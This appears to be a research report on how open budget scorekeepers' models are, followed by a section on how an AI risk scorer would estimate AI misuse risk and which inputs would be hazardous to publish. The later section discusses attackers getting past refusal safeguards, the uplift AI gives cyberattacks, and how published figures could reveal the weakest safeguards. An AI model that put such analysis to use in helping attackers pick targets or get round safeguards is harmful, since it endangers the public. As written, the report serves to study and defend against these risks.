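The models nearly agreed on payroll taxes. About four-fifths of the gap came from income tax revenue, which fell by $412 billion in Yale's model and only $37 billion in the other. By reading Yale's code and talking to its staff, the researchers traced the income tax difference to Yale's assumption that employers who owe more payroll tax will cut pay and benefits to match, with 85 percent of the cut coming from wages. Lower wages reduce income tax revenue. Members of Congress can now debate that assumption instead of choosing between two unexplained totals.

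Readers can also use the code to rule out explanations for a gap between two models' estimates. For a cut in the top capital gains rate from 20 to 18 percent, Yale's model showed a revenue loss of $220 billion and Tax-Calculator showed $122 billion. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the gap probably comes from how each model estimates capital gains in its underlying data. Assumptions about investors' behavior don't explain why Yale's loss is larger. Yale's model assumes that investors sell more assets when the rate falls, which would make the loss smaller, while Tax-Calculator by default assumes no reaction.

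### Bills shaped to their scores

Drafters already write bills with the score in mind. In December 2009, senators working on the Affordable Care Act considered making health insurers pay rebates if they spent less than 90 percent of premiums on care. The CBO said that this rule, combined with the rest of the bill, would make private insurance essentially a government program, so all its premiums would belong in the federal budget. That would have made the bill look much larger. The Senate then set the minimum at 85 percent for large-group plans and 80 percent for other plans.

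Expiry dates are a more common device. The Build Back Better Act, which the House passed in November 2021, extended a larger child tax credit for only one year. Senator Joe Manchin complained of "shell games". Penn Wharton Budget Model's *H.R. 5376, Build Back Better Act* (2021) scored the bill as written and again as if its temporary provisions were permanent. The CBO did the same at Republicans' request, and its ten-year deficit estimate was $0.2 trillion for the bill as written and $3.0 trillion with the provisions made permanent.

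Republicans put expiry dates on several tax breaks in the 2025 reconciliation act. Its new deductions for tips, overtime, older people and car loans last only through 2028, and its $40,000 limit on deductions for state and local taxes returns to $10,000 in 2030, according to the Tax Foundation, a research group in Washington. Ending a tax break early lowers its ten-year cost, though lawmakers can have other reasons for making it temporary.

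These drafters needed to know only that a score covers ten years, or where the agency drew an accounting line, so they could do without the CBO's code. Open models help expose such drafting choices. For example, in the Yale model, a plan to keep the higher deduction limit and enlarge it for married couples costs $24 billion in 2029 and $71 billion in 2031, after the current limit would have expired.

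### What access to the code would change

The code would help a drafter exploit flaws in the model itself. The CBO's tariff model, for example, sets elasticities by industry, but buyers of some products switch suppliers much faster than the industry average. A drafter could look for those products and put tariffs on them, and the model would overestimate the revenue.

Searching through many versions makes this worse even if the model is right on average. Suppose a drafter has many wordings of a provision, none of which would save anything. The model's error for each wording is random, follows a bell curve around zero, and has a standard deviation of $1 billion. One wording picked at random has an expected saving of zero. But the best score will show a false saving, which grows with the number of wordings tried:

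| Wordings tried | Average false saving in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0 |
| 5 | $1.2 billion |
| 100 | $2.5 billion |
| 1,000 | $3.2 billion |

Similar wordings usually share the same errors, so the effect would be smaller. An AI agent could still try a thousand versions overnight. Drafters have begun to use AI for related work. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, used an AI tool called the "Byrd Bot" to help prepare a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The tool writes provisions to fit the Senate's Byrd rule, which requires every provision of a reconciliation bill to affect the budget. It tests text against a rule rather than a score, but a drafter could connect a similar tool to a public budget model.

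Rauh and his colleagues reply that congressional staff already game scores by making small changes to a bill and asking the scorekeepers to rescore it. They argue that open models would reduce these requests, because staff would understand the method better. Outsiders could also report the flaws that drafters exploit.

The table partly supports this reply. A committee that gets five reruns can already get more than a third of the false saving it could get from a thousand. But when staff ask for reruns, the CBO's analysts see each version and may notice what the drafter is doing, whereas with public code they might see only the version that scored best.

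Open code would also be fairer. The CBO must give priority to committees and says it helps individual members only "as time allows". A committee chair can therefore test several drafts in private, while a junior member of the minority may not get an answer on one. With a public model, both could test as many drafts as they liked, and the minority could look for tricks in the majority's bill.

On balance, open code would make gaming easier, spread the ability to do it more evenly, and sometimes make it worse. The CBO could limit the damage by checking suspiciously good results with a second method. In the example, an independent estimate of the winning wording would again average zero, because the luck that made it win would not carry over. Analysts also decide what a bill's text means before they run the model, and drafters can't test that reading by running the code.

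### Independent models and how open they are

Several groups outside government already produce budget estimates, and they disclose very different amounts:

- **Yale's Tax-Simulator and Tax-Calculator.** Both publish the program and the code that prepares its data. To reproduce their main estimates, users must get a restricted 2015 file of tax records from the IRS. Tax-Calculator also runs on a public survey, but the results differ, and the Congressional Research Service recommends that version only for learning how the model works.
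- **PolicyEngine.** This nonprofit publishes the code of its tax and benefit models for the United States and Britain. Anyone can use them on its website without programming.
- **Tax Policy Center.** The center, a joint project of the Urban Institute and the Brookings Institution, describes its methods in writing. Tax Policy Center's *Brief Description of the Tax Model* says its model is similar to those of the CBO, the JCT and the Treasury.
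- **Penn Wharton and the Tax Foundation.** Both mainly publish results and written accounts of their methods.

Even less open groups benefit from shared code. The Tax Foundation (2026) projects its taxpayer records into future years with a method from TaxData, an open-source program. TaxData first increases the incomes and other amounts in the records to match economic forecasts, mostly the CBO's. It then changes how many people each record represents until the totals match known targets.

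Shared methods and data make agreement between models less informative. On the cost of lower tax rates for capital gains and dividends in 2026, Yale's model and Tax-Calculator differ by about $1 billion, but both are about 15 percent above the JCT's figure. Both start from the 2015 file, while the JCT has more recent tax returns. The Congressional Research Service compared estimates of several tax breaks, in billions of dollars for 2026:

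| Tax break | Yale | Tax-Calculator | JCT | Treasury | Tax Policy Center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gains and dividends | 291.2 | 290.0 | 252.3 | 171.8 | 199.3 |
| Child tax credit | 135.9 | 142.5 | 128.4 | 91.1 | 131.6 |
| Earned income tax credit | 71.6 | 73.6 | 67.2 | 69.5 | 71.6 |
| Deduction for owners of unincorporated and similar businesses | 70.1 | 62.0 | 76.4 | 68.1 | 75.5 |
| State and local tax deduction | 60.0 | 55.5 | 59.5 | 51.9 | 54.2 |

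These figures are estimates for existing tax breaks rather than new bills. For the invented changes to income tax rates, the two open models' results were within about 1 percent of each other. For a larger business deduction, Yale's cost estimate was $199 billion and Tax-Calculator's was $67 billion, because the 2015 file lacks the business details that determine the deduction. The researchers could trace some gaps between the open models to particular assumptions, but could only list likely causes for the gaps with the JCT.

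### Would Congress lose its single number?

Megan McArdle objected that if the models were open, politicians would run their own versions and pick the result they liked. They can already pick among outside estimates, and official bodies disagree too. The JCT's figure for capital gains and dividends is $80 billion higher than the Treasury's, although both have access to tax returns. In 2025 the Senate Budget Committee chose a second baseline, which gave Congress two official totals for the same tax provisions, almost $4 trillion apart.

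Budget rules would still give the official score a force that rival estimates lack. The Congressional Research Service now runs the two open models for members drafting tax bills, but it tells them the results are unofficial. CBO also checks its own forecasts against rival ones. In its 2026 outlook, CBO compared its economic forecast with those of more than 40 private economists and with a separate survey of more than 30 forecasters.

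Open code does make it easier to mislabel estimates. A lobbyist could change one elasticity in the CBO's tariff model and advertise the answer as "the CBO model's" estimate. Community models also change over time, and the Policy Simulation Library's *Cost-of-Capital-Calculator* page warns that its model's results will change as outside contributors improve it. Anyone who publishes an estimate should name the exact version and list every changed assumption, and only the CBO should be able to call a run official.

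### AI-built scores

In late November 2026, a Washington Post opinion piece on AI and budget scoring argued that the CBO would face more competition than ever, and that this would be good for both Congress and the agency (RealClearPolitics, *AI Breaks Another Washington Monopoly*, 2026).

PolicyEngine had tried a version of this a year earlier. It divided a policy study among three AI agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. One fetched data, one wrote the program and one wrote the report. PolicyEngine (2025) found that the system did better at showing how a policy affects different groups than at handling interactions between benefits. Such interactions matter for large bills, as the overlapping food assistance cuts in the 2025 act showed. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the test is weak evidence of what agents can do now.

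An agent that runs Tax-Calculator or Tax-Simulator would have that model's strengths and weaknesses, so the July 2026 comparison suggests that it could give useful early estimates for changes to tax rates but unreliable ones for some business deductions. For health insurance, the agent would have to build its own simulation, because the CBO has not fully released the one it uses.

An AI-built model could closely match official scores without being sound. The CBO has published thousands of estimates, and an AI system could learn to imitate them, including their mistakes, without modelling how people respond to a policy. A fair test would use new bills. The AI system would have to publish its estimate, code and assumptions before the official score came out, and researchers would then compare both estimates with actual spending where they could measure it.

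## How open are other official scorekeepers?

Other official scorekeepers differ widely in how much they disclose. The Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) describes its models but doesn't publish some important assumptions. Britain's scorekeeper rates the uncertainty of every policy estimate. Australia's lets the politician who asked for an estimate decide whether anyone else sees it. In France, a student went to court for the source code of the state's tax calculator and won.

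### The Joint Committee on Taxation

CBO scores include the JCT's tax estimates, so even if the CBO published every model it owns, readers of a large tax bill's score would still find a figure they couldn't examine.

The Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) does explain its methods in writing. *Overview of Revenue Estimating Responsibilities* lists its main simulation models, which cover individuals, corporations, cross-border business, and estates and gifts, and refers readers to a 2011 report for its conventional methods. The staff also publish an updated "offset" each year, which outsiders can use directly. The offset is the share of revenue from a new excise tax or tariff that the government loses through lower income and payroll tax receipts. If it were 25 percent, an excise tax that collected $10 billion would add only $7.5 billion to total revenue.

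The Joint Committee on Taxation points to journal articles from 2020 and 2021 for one of its models of the whole economy. Roll Call's *Complex Models Determine Dynamic Scoring* explains that the people in this type of model foresee the entire future path of the economy, so the model has no solution if the government's debt is unsustainable. The committee's staff therefore have to assume how a future Congress would bring the debt under control. An outsider who knew all the equations would still need that assumption to get the same answer.

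The overview mentions no release of code. Tax returns are confidential, which explains part of this. But some of the models are small spreadsheets, and publishing the table of elasticities that Rauh and his colleagues want seems unlikely to expose anyone's return.

The JCT also keeps requests for estimates from members of Congress confidential. It received 8,612 requests in 2013, the most ever, and 2,328 in 2022. The staff won't confirm that a request exists, and they send the estimate only to the member who asked. They publish an estimate when it appears in a public document or when Congress is about to vote on a major tax bill. Confidentiality protects members' drafts, but the staff could publish their standard assumptions without revealing who had asked for what.

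The JCT is therefore more closed than the CBO, as critics have long charged. Liberty Lens argues that the CBO's new code releases make the JCT's silence "all the more conspicuous". The Heritage Foundation's *Transparency in Revenue Estimating* had already ranked the CBO as more willing to disclose its revenue methods than the JCT or the Treasury's tax analysts.

### Britain's uncertainty ratings

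The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official forecasts for the British economy and public finances. It publishes the macroeconomic model behind its economic forecast, but government departments build many of the policy costings, as scores are called in Britain. The OBR questions the departments' analysts, who often show how the result changes under other assumptions. It then decides whether to certify the costing.

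The government publishes notes explaining the larger costings. HM Treasury's *Spring Statement 2025* (2025) describes each measure, the income or spending it applies to, the method, the allowance for people's reactions and the main uncertainties. Readers can follow the reasoning, but the notes don't include the departments' models. So the OBR's openness about its own model, like the CBO's, doesn't extend to estimates that come from elsewhere.

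The OBR gives every costing an uncertainty rating. Its staff rate the data, the behavioural response and the modelling separately, identify which of the three worries them most, and assign an overall rating (OBR, 2025). The OBR's main forecast document highlights any measure rated "high" or "very high".

Suppose that, for the invented $1,000 benefit, good records show how many people are eligible, but no similar program exists to show how many will claim. The calculation is one multiplication. The staff might rate the data and modelling "low" and the behaviour "high", name behaviour as the main concern, and rate the whole costing "high". A reader would learn which assumption to question first, but not how many dollars the cost would change if that assumption were wrong.

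Representative Smucker suggested similar confidence labels for the CBO. Britain's OBR has ratings going back to 2014 in a public database, which suggests that such labels are practical. Outsiders could use the ratings to test whether the costings marked as most uncertain turned out to be the least accurate, at least for measures whose results can be observed. According to the OBR's *Policy costings*, a second database breaks down every tax measure since 1970 and every spending measure since 2010. A third lists policies that ministers have announced but that don't yet affect the forecast.

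### A Dutch model that anyone can try

The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB) forecasts the Dutch economy and analyses the plans of new governing coalitions. The CPB says Saffier 3.0 has been its main model for both since December 2021. A public CPB web tool lets anyone run simulations with Saffier and see, for example, how much revenue a higher income tax would raise or how higher social transfers would affect the economy.

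The CPB also publishes technical documentation. *Saffier 3.0* explains that its economists estimated the model on quarterly data from 1996 to 2019 and made it more compact and transparent than the previous version. A critic can see that the data stop before the pandemic and ask whether people and firms have behaved the same way since.

For an official projection, the CPB runs Saffier alongside several detailed fiscal models, some forecasting tools, and NiGEM, a world economic model from a British research institute. Someone who enters a tax rise in the web tool gets only Saffier's estimate, which may differ from the figure the CPB would publish after using all of these.

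### Confidential costings in Australia and Canada

Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO) opened in 2012, mainly to help politicians outside the government, who can't ask the public service to cost their ideas. Any member of parliament can submit a policy in confidence. The PBO must keep both the request and the answer secret, and agencies that supply data must not discuss the request with their ministers' offices. The PBO is also exempt from freedom of information requests (Parkinson, 2026, *Independent post-election review of the Parliamentary Budget Office*).

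The member receives a written costing that sets out the policy, the main assumptions, the method and the uncertainties. The PBO aims to include enough detail for an informed reader to understand the approach and potentially replicate it. Outside election campaigns, the member decides whether anyone else may read the costing.

Politicians seem to value this secrecy. In the weeks before a general election, parties can ask the PBO to cost policies they have already announced, but it must publish the request and the result. Nobody did so in 2022 or 2025. Publication may not be the reason, because the parties had already had years to get confidential costings, and the PBO completed more than 2,600 requests in the parliament that ended in 2025.

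Voters learn much more after the election, when the PBO publishes a report on the major parties' promises, with a separate costing document for each one that would noticeably affect the budget. The 2025 edition included more than 2,500 pages of documentation. It let readers see exactly which assumption was disputed in the costing of a plan by the Coalition, the main opposition group, to shrink the public service. The PBO had inferred from other budget figures that the government already expected to cut 22,500 staff, so it credited the plan with smaller savings. The Coalition called this baseline "fictitious" because ministers had denied planning such cuts.

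Confidentiality may also delay corrections. After the 2022 election, several departments complained that costings for the winning Labor Party had greatly understated the money they would need to carry out its policies. The departments might have noticed the problem earlier if the costings had been public. But parties might then have asked for fewer costings, so it is unclear whether full publication would have produced better policies.

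Like the CBO's critics, some members of parliament call the PBO a "black box", but their main complaint is that they can't tell when an answer will arrive, and only part of it is that the assumptions are unclear. In 2024–25 the PBO reported a median time of 15 working days per costing option, excluding time when requests were on hold. With that time included, the median was 22 days. Parkinson recommended that the PBO tell members how many requests are waiting, which it could do without revealing anyone's policy.

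The PBO also offers public tools, including SMART, a model of personal income tax. PBO analysts use SMART for official work, and it has cut the time for income tax costings from days or weeks to hours. A reusable model can evidently save time whether or not it is public.

Lack of money limits some of the PBO's other disclosures. The office has the equivalent of 44 full-time staff, and its funding hasn't grown in real terms since 2019–20. For a few years it published comparisons of past costings with what later happened, but it stopped in late 2021 to prepare for an election.

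Before a Canadian general election, a party can ask the Parliamentary Budget Officer for a confidential estimate of a policy that it hasn't announced. The office publishes the estimate once the party announces the policy, so a party can quietly drop an idea that turns out to cost too much. Parties released dozens of these estimates during the 2019 and 2021 campaigns. For many tax and benefit proposals, the office uses a simulation model from Statistics Canada, the national statistics agency. The agency built the model's database to be non-confidential and lets outsiders run the model, but they still need the office's assumptions about how people would react.

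### How France released its tax code

In May 2014 an economics student in Paris asked the French tax office for the source code of its income tax simulator. He was also working briefly for the government's open data team on OpenFisca, an open-source model of taxes and benefits. The tax office didn't hand over the code, so he appealed to the national commission on access to administrative documents.

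The tax office told the commission that the code consisted of many files that would need heavy processing before anyone could use them, so the document didn't really exist. The commission rejected this argument (CADA, 2015). It found that an agency doesn't have to create a new document, but can't withhold an existing one just because it would be hard to reuse. The student was therefore entitled to the files as the tax office kept them.

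The finance ministry still didn't release the code, so the student sued. The ministry now argued that the law covered only finished documents and that software is never finished. The Tribunal administratif de Paris (2016), the city's administrative court, ruled on 10 March 2016 that each version of a program counts as a finished document. It gave the ministry two months to hand over the code. The judges refused to order a release to the general public, because only people who ask for a document have a right to it.

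The tax office went further than the court required. On 1 April it published the code that had calculated the tax on 2014 incomes, and De Jaeger (2016) reported in *Le Figaro* that it was inviting developers to build new services for taxpayers. It began a two-day programming event the same day. Participants proposed eight projects, and the winners made the calculator run faster, according to IOTA's *The French Tax Administration (DGFIP) holds a Hackathon*. By late 2017 the tax office had also published the code for the other years from 2010 to 2015, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Open Calculation Models and Simulators*.

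Outsiders still couldn't reproduce everyone's tax bill from the code the French tax office had published. According to *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020), the office had released most of its tax rules, about 90,000 lines in its own programming language, M. It withheld a 35,000-line program that runs those rules several times with different inputs and combines the results. Officials feared that a taxpayer could exploit a security flaw in that program by entering malicious data.

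The three researchers set out to rebuild the missing part, but first they had to work out how M behaves, which took more than a year. In M, a blank box on a tax form isn't the same as a zero. A blank plus zero gives zero, but a blank times two stays blank. The researchers invented test households, entered them into the tax office's online simulator, and compared its results with their own. Once they had shown they could do this, officials let them read the unpublished code in the tax office, provided they took no information away.

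Merigoux and colleagues then wrote an open-source replacement called Mlang, which passed all the tax office's private tests. They repeated the tests with far more precise arithmetic and found that ordinary rounding caused no errors. The tax office agreed to use Mlang for its calculations. The program appeared in the tax office's public repository in early 2026, and code.gouv.fr's *Mlang* lists that repository.

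This is the most successful outside check of these cases, but the researchers had an easier task than someone checking a budget score. The law determines what a household owes, so each test has a right answer. The calculator doesn't predict how many people will claim a new credit or how much less they will earn if their tax rises.

Another French program, Ines, does more of a scorekeeper's work. The national statistics institute and the social affairs ministry use it to simulate taxes and benefits across the population, and published its code in 2016. *L'Insee et la Drees ouvrent le code source du modèle Ines*, an article on the software site LinuxFr, points out that people who don't apply for the data Ines uses can only read the code or adapt it to other data.

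### Law, money or habit?

| Body | What is public | What is secret or missing | What outsiders can do or have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCT (United States) | Written methods, yearly tax offset | Tax returns, chosen elasticities, members' requests | Compare its estimates with those of open models |
| OBR (Britain) | Macroeconomic model, uncertainty ratings | Departments' costing models | See which part of a costing is weakest |
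| CPB (Netherlands) | Model documentation, simulation tool | Other models, which the tool leaves out | Run their own simulations |
| PBO (Australia) | Costings of election promises, tax and budget tools | Other costings, unless the member releases them | Dispute assumptions after the vote |
| PBO (Canada) | Estimates of announced promises | Estimates of promises not yet announced | Run the same tax and benefit model |
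| Tax office (France) | Most of the tax rules as code | Program that combines the results | Rebuilt the program and matched official tests |

Some laws require secrecy, as with tax returns and Australian costings, while others require disclosure, which is how the French student won. Americans can't use his strategy on the CBO or the JCT, because the US Freedom of Information Act covers executive agencies and not Congress, which both serve.

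Money matters for continuing work, such as Australia's comparisons of costings with results, but it doesn't explain well why a scorekeeper would keep secret a short table of elasticities or the number of requests in its queue. Habit or caution seems a better explanation. The French tax office said that its files needed heavy processing, yet it published them three weeks after losing in court. It had probably begun planning the programming event before the judgment, so the ruling may not be the only reason it published.

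Six bodies are too few to show which of these limits matters most, especially since they do different jobs. France's calculator applies existing law, Australia's PBO serves individual politicians, and the OBR checks costings that others have made. France also had a disclosure law and an open data team inside the government. The sample isn't random either, since well-known releases and disputes are easier to find than refusals that got little attention. It also omits most independent fiscal institutions, since 29 of the OECD's 38 member countries have at least one, according to an OECD count that Parkinson cites.

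Following one body before and after a single change would be more informative. For example, if Congress extended the Show Your Work Act to the JCT without giving it more staff, the JCT's next releases would show how much a legal duty alone can increase openness.

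## What would an AI risk scorer's model contain, and which parts would be dangerous to publish?

An AI risk scorer would be an independent body that estimates the risk from an AI developer's systems, or checks the developer's own estimate. Its model would combine the number of likely attackers, their chances of success with and without AI, and the harm from each success. Budget scorekeepers keep some inputs secret to protect taxpayers and firms, but a risk scorer would also have to consider whether its findings could help an attacker. It could probably publish the general structure of its model and most of its totals. It would be much riskier to release the success rate of each step in an attack and the failure rate of each safeguard.

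### Who has proposed a scorer

The closest proposal is the Yale economist Jason Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). He suggests that a government agency or its contractor run several AI models, called evaluators, inside the leading AI companies. The evaluators could read each company's code, training runs and research notes. They would estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company carried on as planned. One sample question is how likely an AI-assisted biological incident is to kill at least a million people by a set date if a company releases a certain model without stronger safeguards.

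A high enough probability would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in development. The evaluators would give the regulator only the probabilities and sealed records explaining them. Even if the regulator published the probabilities, outsiders would see no more of the reasoning than readers of a budget score that gives only a total.

Congress is considering a less mathematical version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside verifiers. The verifiers would report at least every six months on whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risk well enough. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Verifiers would have to weigh the probability and size of the risks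 against those of the benefits, but the bill doesn't require them to publish a number or use a quantitative model.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July with support from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

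Other proposals cover parts of a scorer's job. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test the most powerful AI systems before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. PYMNTS reports that the department would also collect data on the likelihood of AI accidents and misuse. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which imagines a single national project to build very advanced AI, calls for a team, separate from the people managing the risk, to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. A bill from October 2026 would revive Congress's old technology assessment office and have it answer members' questions within two weeks. As Will (2026) describes it in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, the office would provide general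 advice on science and technology rather than risk estimates.

### How published risk models work

Researchers outside government have already built models that a scorer could start from. The most detailed come from SaferAI, a French nonprofit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to the end, and how much harm results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments.

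For each kind of attack, the researchers first estimated the yearly damage if attackers got no useful help from AI. They used historical data and expert review to set four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. To estimate the chance of success, they divided the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 broad objectives. They assumed an attack fails if any step fails, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given that the previous step succeeded.

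Next they estimated uplift, the amount by which AI would change these numbers, using two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench has 40 tasks like those in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers asked cybersecurity experts to imagine that attackers had full use of an AI system that could solve a given task and every easier one, and to estimate each quantity in that case. When a new AI system comes out, a user can look up its benchmark results and find the matching estimates without consulting the experts again.

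Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part, and they covered only one of the nine kinds of attack, ransomware against small firms. Each estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them. This process takes weeks or months, so for the other eight kinds of attack the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts.

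The researchers combined the answers with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different random inputs. In each run, the program picks one expert, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range and multiplies the values. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is, and a user can find in it the probability that damage will exceed, say, $1 billion a year. The method produces such ranges automatically once the experts have answered, whereas the CBO's scores of bills generally leave them out.

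In seven of the nine cases, the modeled risk was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. But the size of the increase depended heavily on who estimated it. For the one attack that both groups assessed, human experts sometimes expected an increase more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact figures for decisions.

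GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, has since modelled computer worms, programs that spread by themselves. Its *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts what would happen if AI that could help build destructive worms became widely available. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most.

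Both projects can model familiar crimes more reliably than unprecedented disasters. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a catastrophic attack on the US power grid would mean a blackout of about a week for around 100 million people, some 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid so far. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list all the ways advanced AI might cause harm, and proposes that analysts repeatedly imagine new catastrophes and assign losses and probabilities to them. A scorer that used only past attacks would leave such events out of its total.

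There is also no standard format for risk estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, and that the estimate may be in words rather than numbers. Two developers could therefore both comply with estimates that nobody can compare. An official scorer could at least apply one method to all developers.

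### A worked example

An invented example shows what goes into such an estimate. Suppose 50 criminal groups can attempt a certain kind of large cyberattack, and each tries once every five years on average. That makes 10 attempts a year. If 1 percent succeed, there is an average of one successful attack per decade.

Now suppose AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.5. The expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 0.15 a year, or about one every seven years. If each success costs $2 billion, AI adds $100 million a year to the expected damage, raising it from $200 million to $300 million.

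The result depends heavily on the uplift. An uplift of 1.1 would add $20 million a year, and an uplift of 3 would add $400 million. AI might also draw in new attackers. With 75 groups instead of 50 and the original uplift of 1.5, the added damage would be $250 million a year.

The 1 percent would come from smaller estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) divides an attack on a large company into three steps, each with its own probability. If the steps in the invented attack succeed 20, 25 and 20 percent of the time, the overall chance is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20, or 1 percent. An AI system that raised only the last step's probability to 30 percent would produce the whole uplift of 1.5.

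Waiting to see what happens would be a poor test of this model. If successful attacks occur at random, the chance of five years without one is about 61 percent at the old rate and 47 percent at the new one, so five years without a successful attack would be weak evidence about which rate was right. Most budget scores are also hard to test against what later happens.

The SaferAI models assume that attackers have full use of the AI system. Murray and colleagues left out safeguards, such as training a system to refuse harmful requests, because determined attackers could usually get around them in 2025. A scorer comparing several developers would need to include safeguards in its model. If only 40 percent of attackers could get past a system's safeguards, the system would add $40 million a year rather than $100 million.

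The scorer could publish some versions of each number more safely than others:

| Term | Usually harmless | Possibly hazardous | Possibly confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | The total, 50 | Which groups the authorities have missed | Police and intelligence sources |
| Attempts per group | The average, 0.2 a year | Which attempts nobody detected | Security firms' records |
| Chance of success | The overall 1 percent | The chance at each step | Victims' accounts of how their defences failed |
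| Uplift | The overall factor of 1.5 | The uplift at each step | Tests of unreleased AI systems |
| Damage | The average, $2 billion | The damage for each kind of target | Insurance claims |
| Safeguards | What they are meant to prevent | How often each one fails, and why | The developer's internal tests |

The same number often has a harmless form and a hazardous one, which differ mostly in detail. Information in the last column may not help attackers, but a victim may want to hide a breach from its customers, or a developer may want to protect trade secrets. The scorer should label confidentiality and hazard separately, because a confidential number can be published if its owner agrees, but a hazardous one may be dangerous to publish even with the owner's agreement.

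### How a risk model can help an attacker

A risk model can be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. A scorer that compares several ways of causing the same disaster will rank them. Defenders need this ranking to decide what to protect, but an attacker could use it to choose a method.

The success rates of the steps also show which obstacle matters most. Perfecting a step that already works 90 percent of the time raises the overall chance of success by only a ninth, while perfecting one that works 20 percent of the time multiplies it by five. Murray and colleagues present finding such bottlenecks as a benefit of their method, because defenders could concentrate on them. The SaferAI cyber study also published how much AI helps with each of MITRE's broad objectives. Those figures probably give an attacker little practical help, because they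 are so general and the results varied from one kind of attack to the next.

Totals can reveal weak safeguards even if the scorer hides the safeguard data. Suppose two AI systems are equally capable, and the scorer announces that one adds $80 million a year to expected damage and the other $20 million. Attackers would know which system to try. If they also knew that either system would add $100 million without safeguards, they could work out that 80 percent of attackers get past the first system's safeguards and 20 percent get past the second's. A drug maker's rebate could be reverse-engineered the same way. Before publishing, the scorer could give the developer with the weaker safeguards a short time to fix them, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

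How much an attacker would learn depends on the field. Established cybercriminals know their own failures better than any modeller. Murray and colleagues say they lacked good data because attackers reveal little and victims often hide attacks, so they filled the gaps with public reports and expert judgement. Defenders and beginners are therefore more likely to learn from their numbers than experienced gangs are. In biology, far fewer people have tried to cause mass harm, so a would-be attacker could learn much more from an expert ranking of methods. The damage would also be harder to limit, because a new vaccine takes much longer than a software patch, which can be ready in days.

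### Nuclear plant models

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has dealt with a similar problem for decades. In 1975 it published WASH-1400, the first systematic study of reactor accidents to use probabilities. The SaferAI researchers hope AI will follow the same path, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, their online introduction to the models. Because WASH-1400 was public, critics could attack it. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty of its results and was very hard to follow. The next year, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

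The commission now has a computer model of the accident risks at each US nuclear plant, which its staff use to judge how serious a fault or incident was. It withholds these models for security reasons, and it tightened this policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But it publishes handbooks on its methods, general studies of reactor risk, and many of its conclusions about particular incidents.

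A made-up plant shows why publishing the models can be dangerous. The plant has two cooling pumps, each with a 1 percent chance of failing when needed, and both depend on one power supply with a 0.1 percent chance of failing. Cooling stops if the power supply fails or if both pumps fail, which has a 0.01 percent chance of happening. The power supply accounts for about nine-tenths of the risk. A safety engineer would use this result to justify buying a second power supply, but a saboteur could also use it to pick a target.

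Publishing the model's structure but hiding its probabilities would not protect this plant, because a diagram showing that both pumps depend on the same power supply would be enough to show the saboteur the weak point. The commission instead separates general methods from models of real sites. An AI risk scorer could do the same by explaining how it represents safeguards in general without publishing a diagram of the safeguards on a particular AI system.

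The comparison is limited because pumps and valves fail often enough to give engineers data, and a safety report doesn't change how they fail. An AI risk scorer would depend much more on expert opinion, so it would need outside criticism more.

### The bioterrorism assessment

The Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment is closer to AI misuse, because it deals with people who choose to cause harm. Its first version, completed in 2006, compared the risks from 28 biological agents to help the government plan its defences. The results are classified. At the department's request, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the methods and published a highly critical report in 2008. The committee recommended against basing decisions on the assessment until the department corrected its faults.

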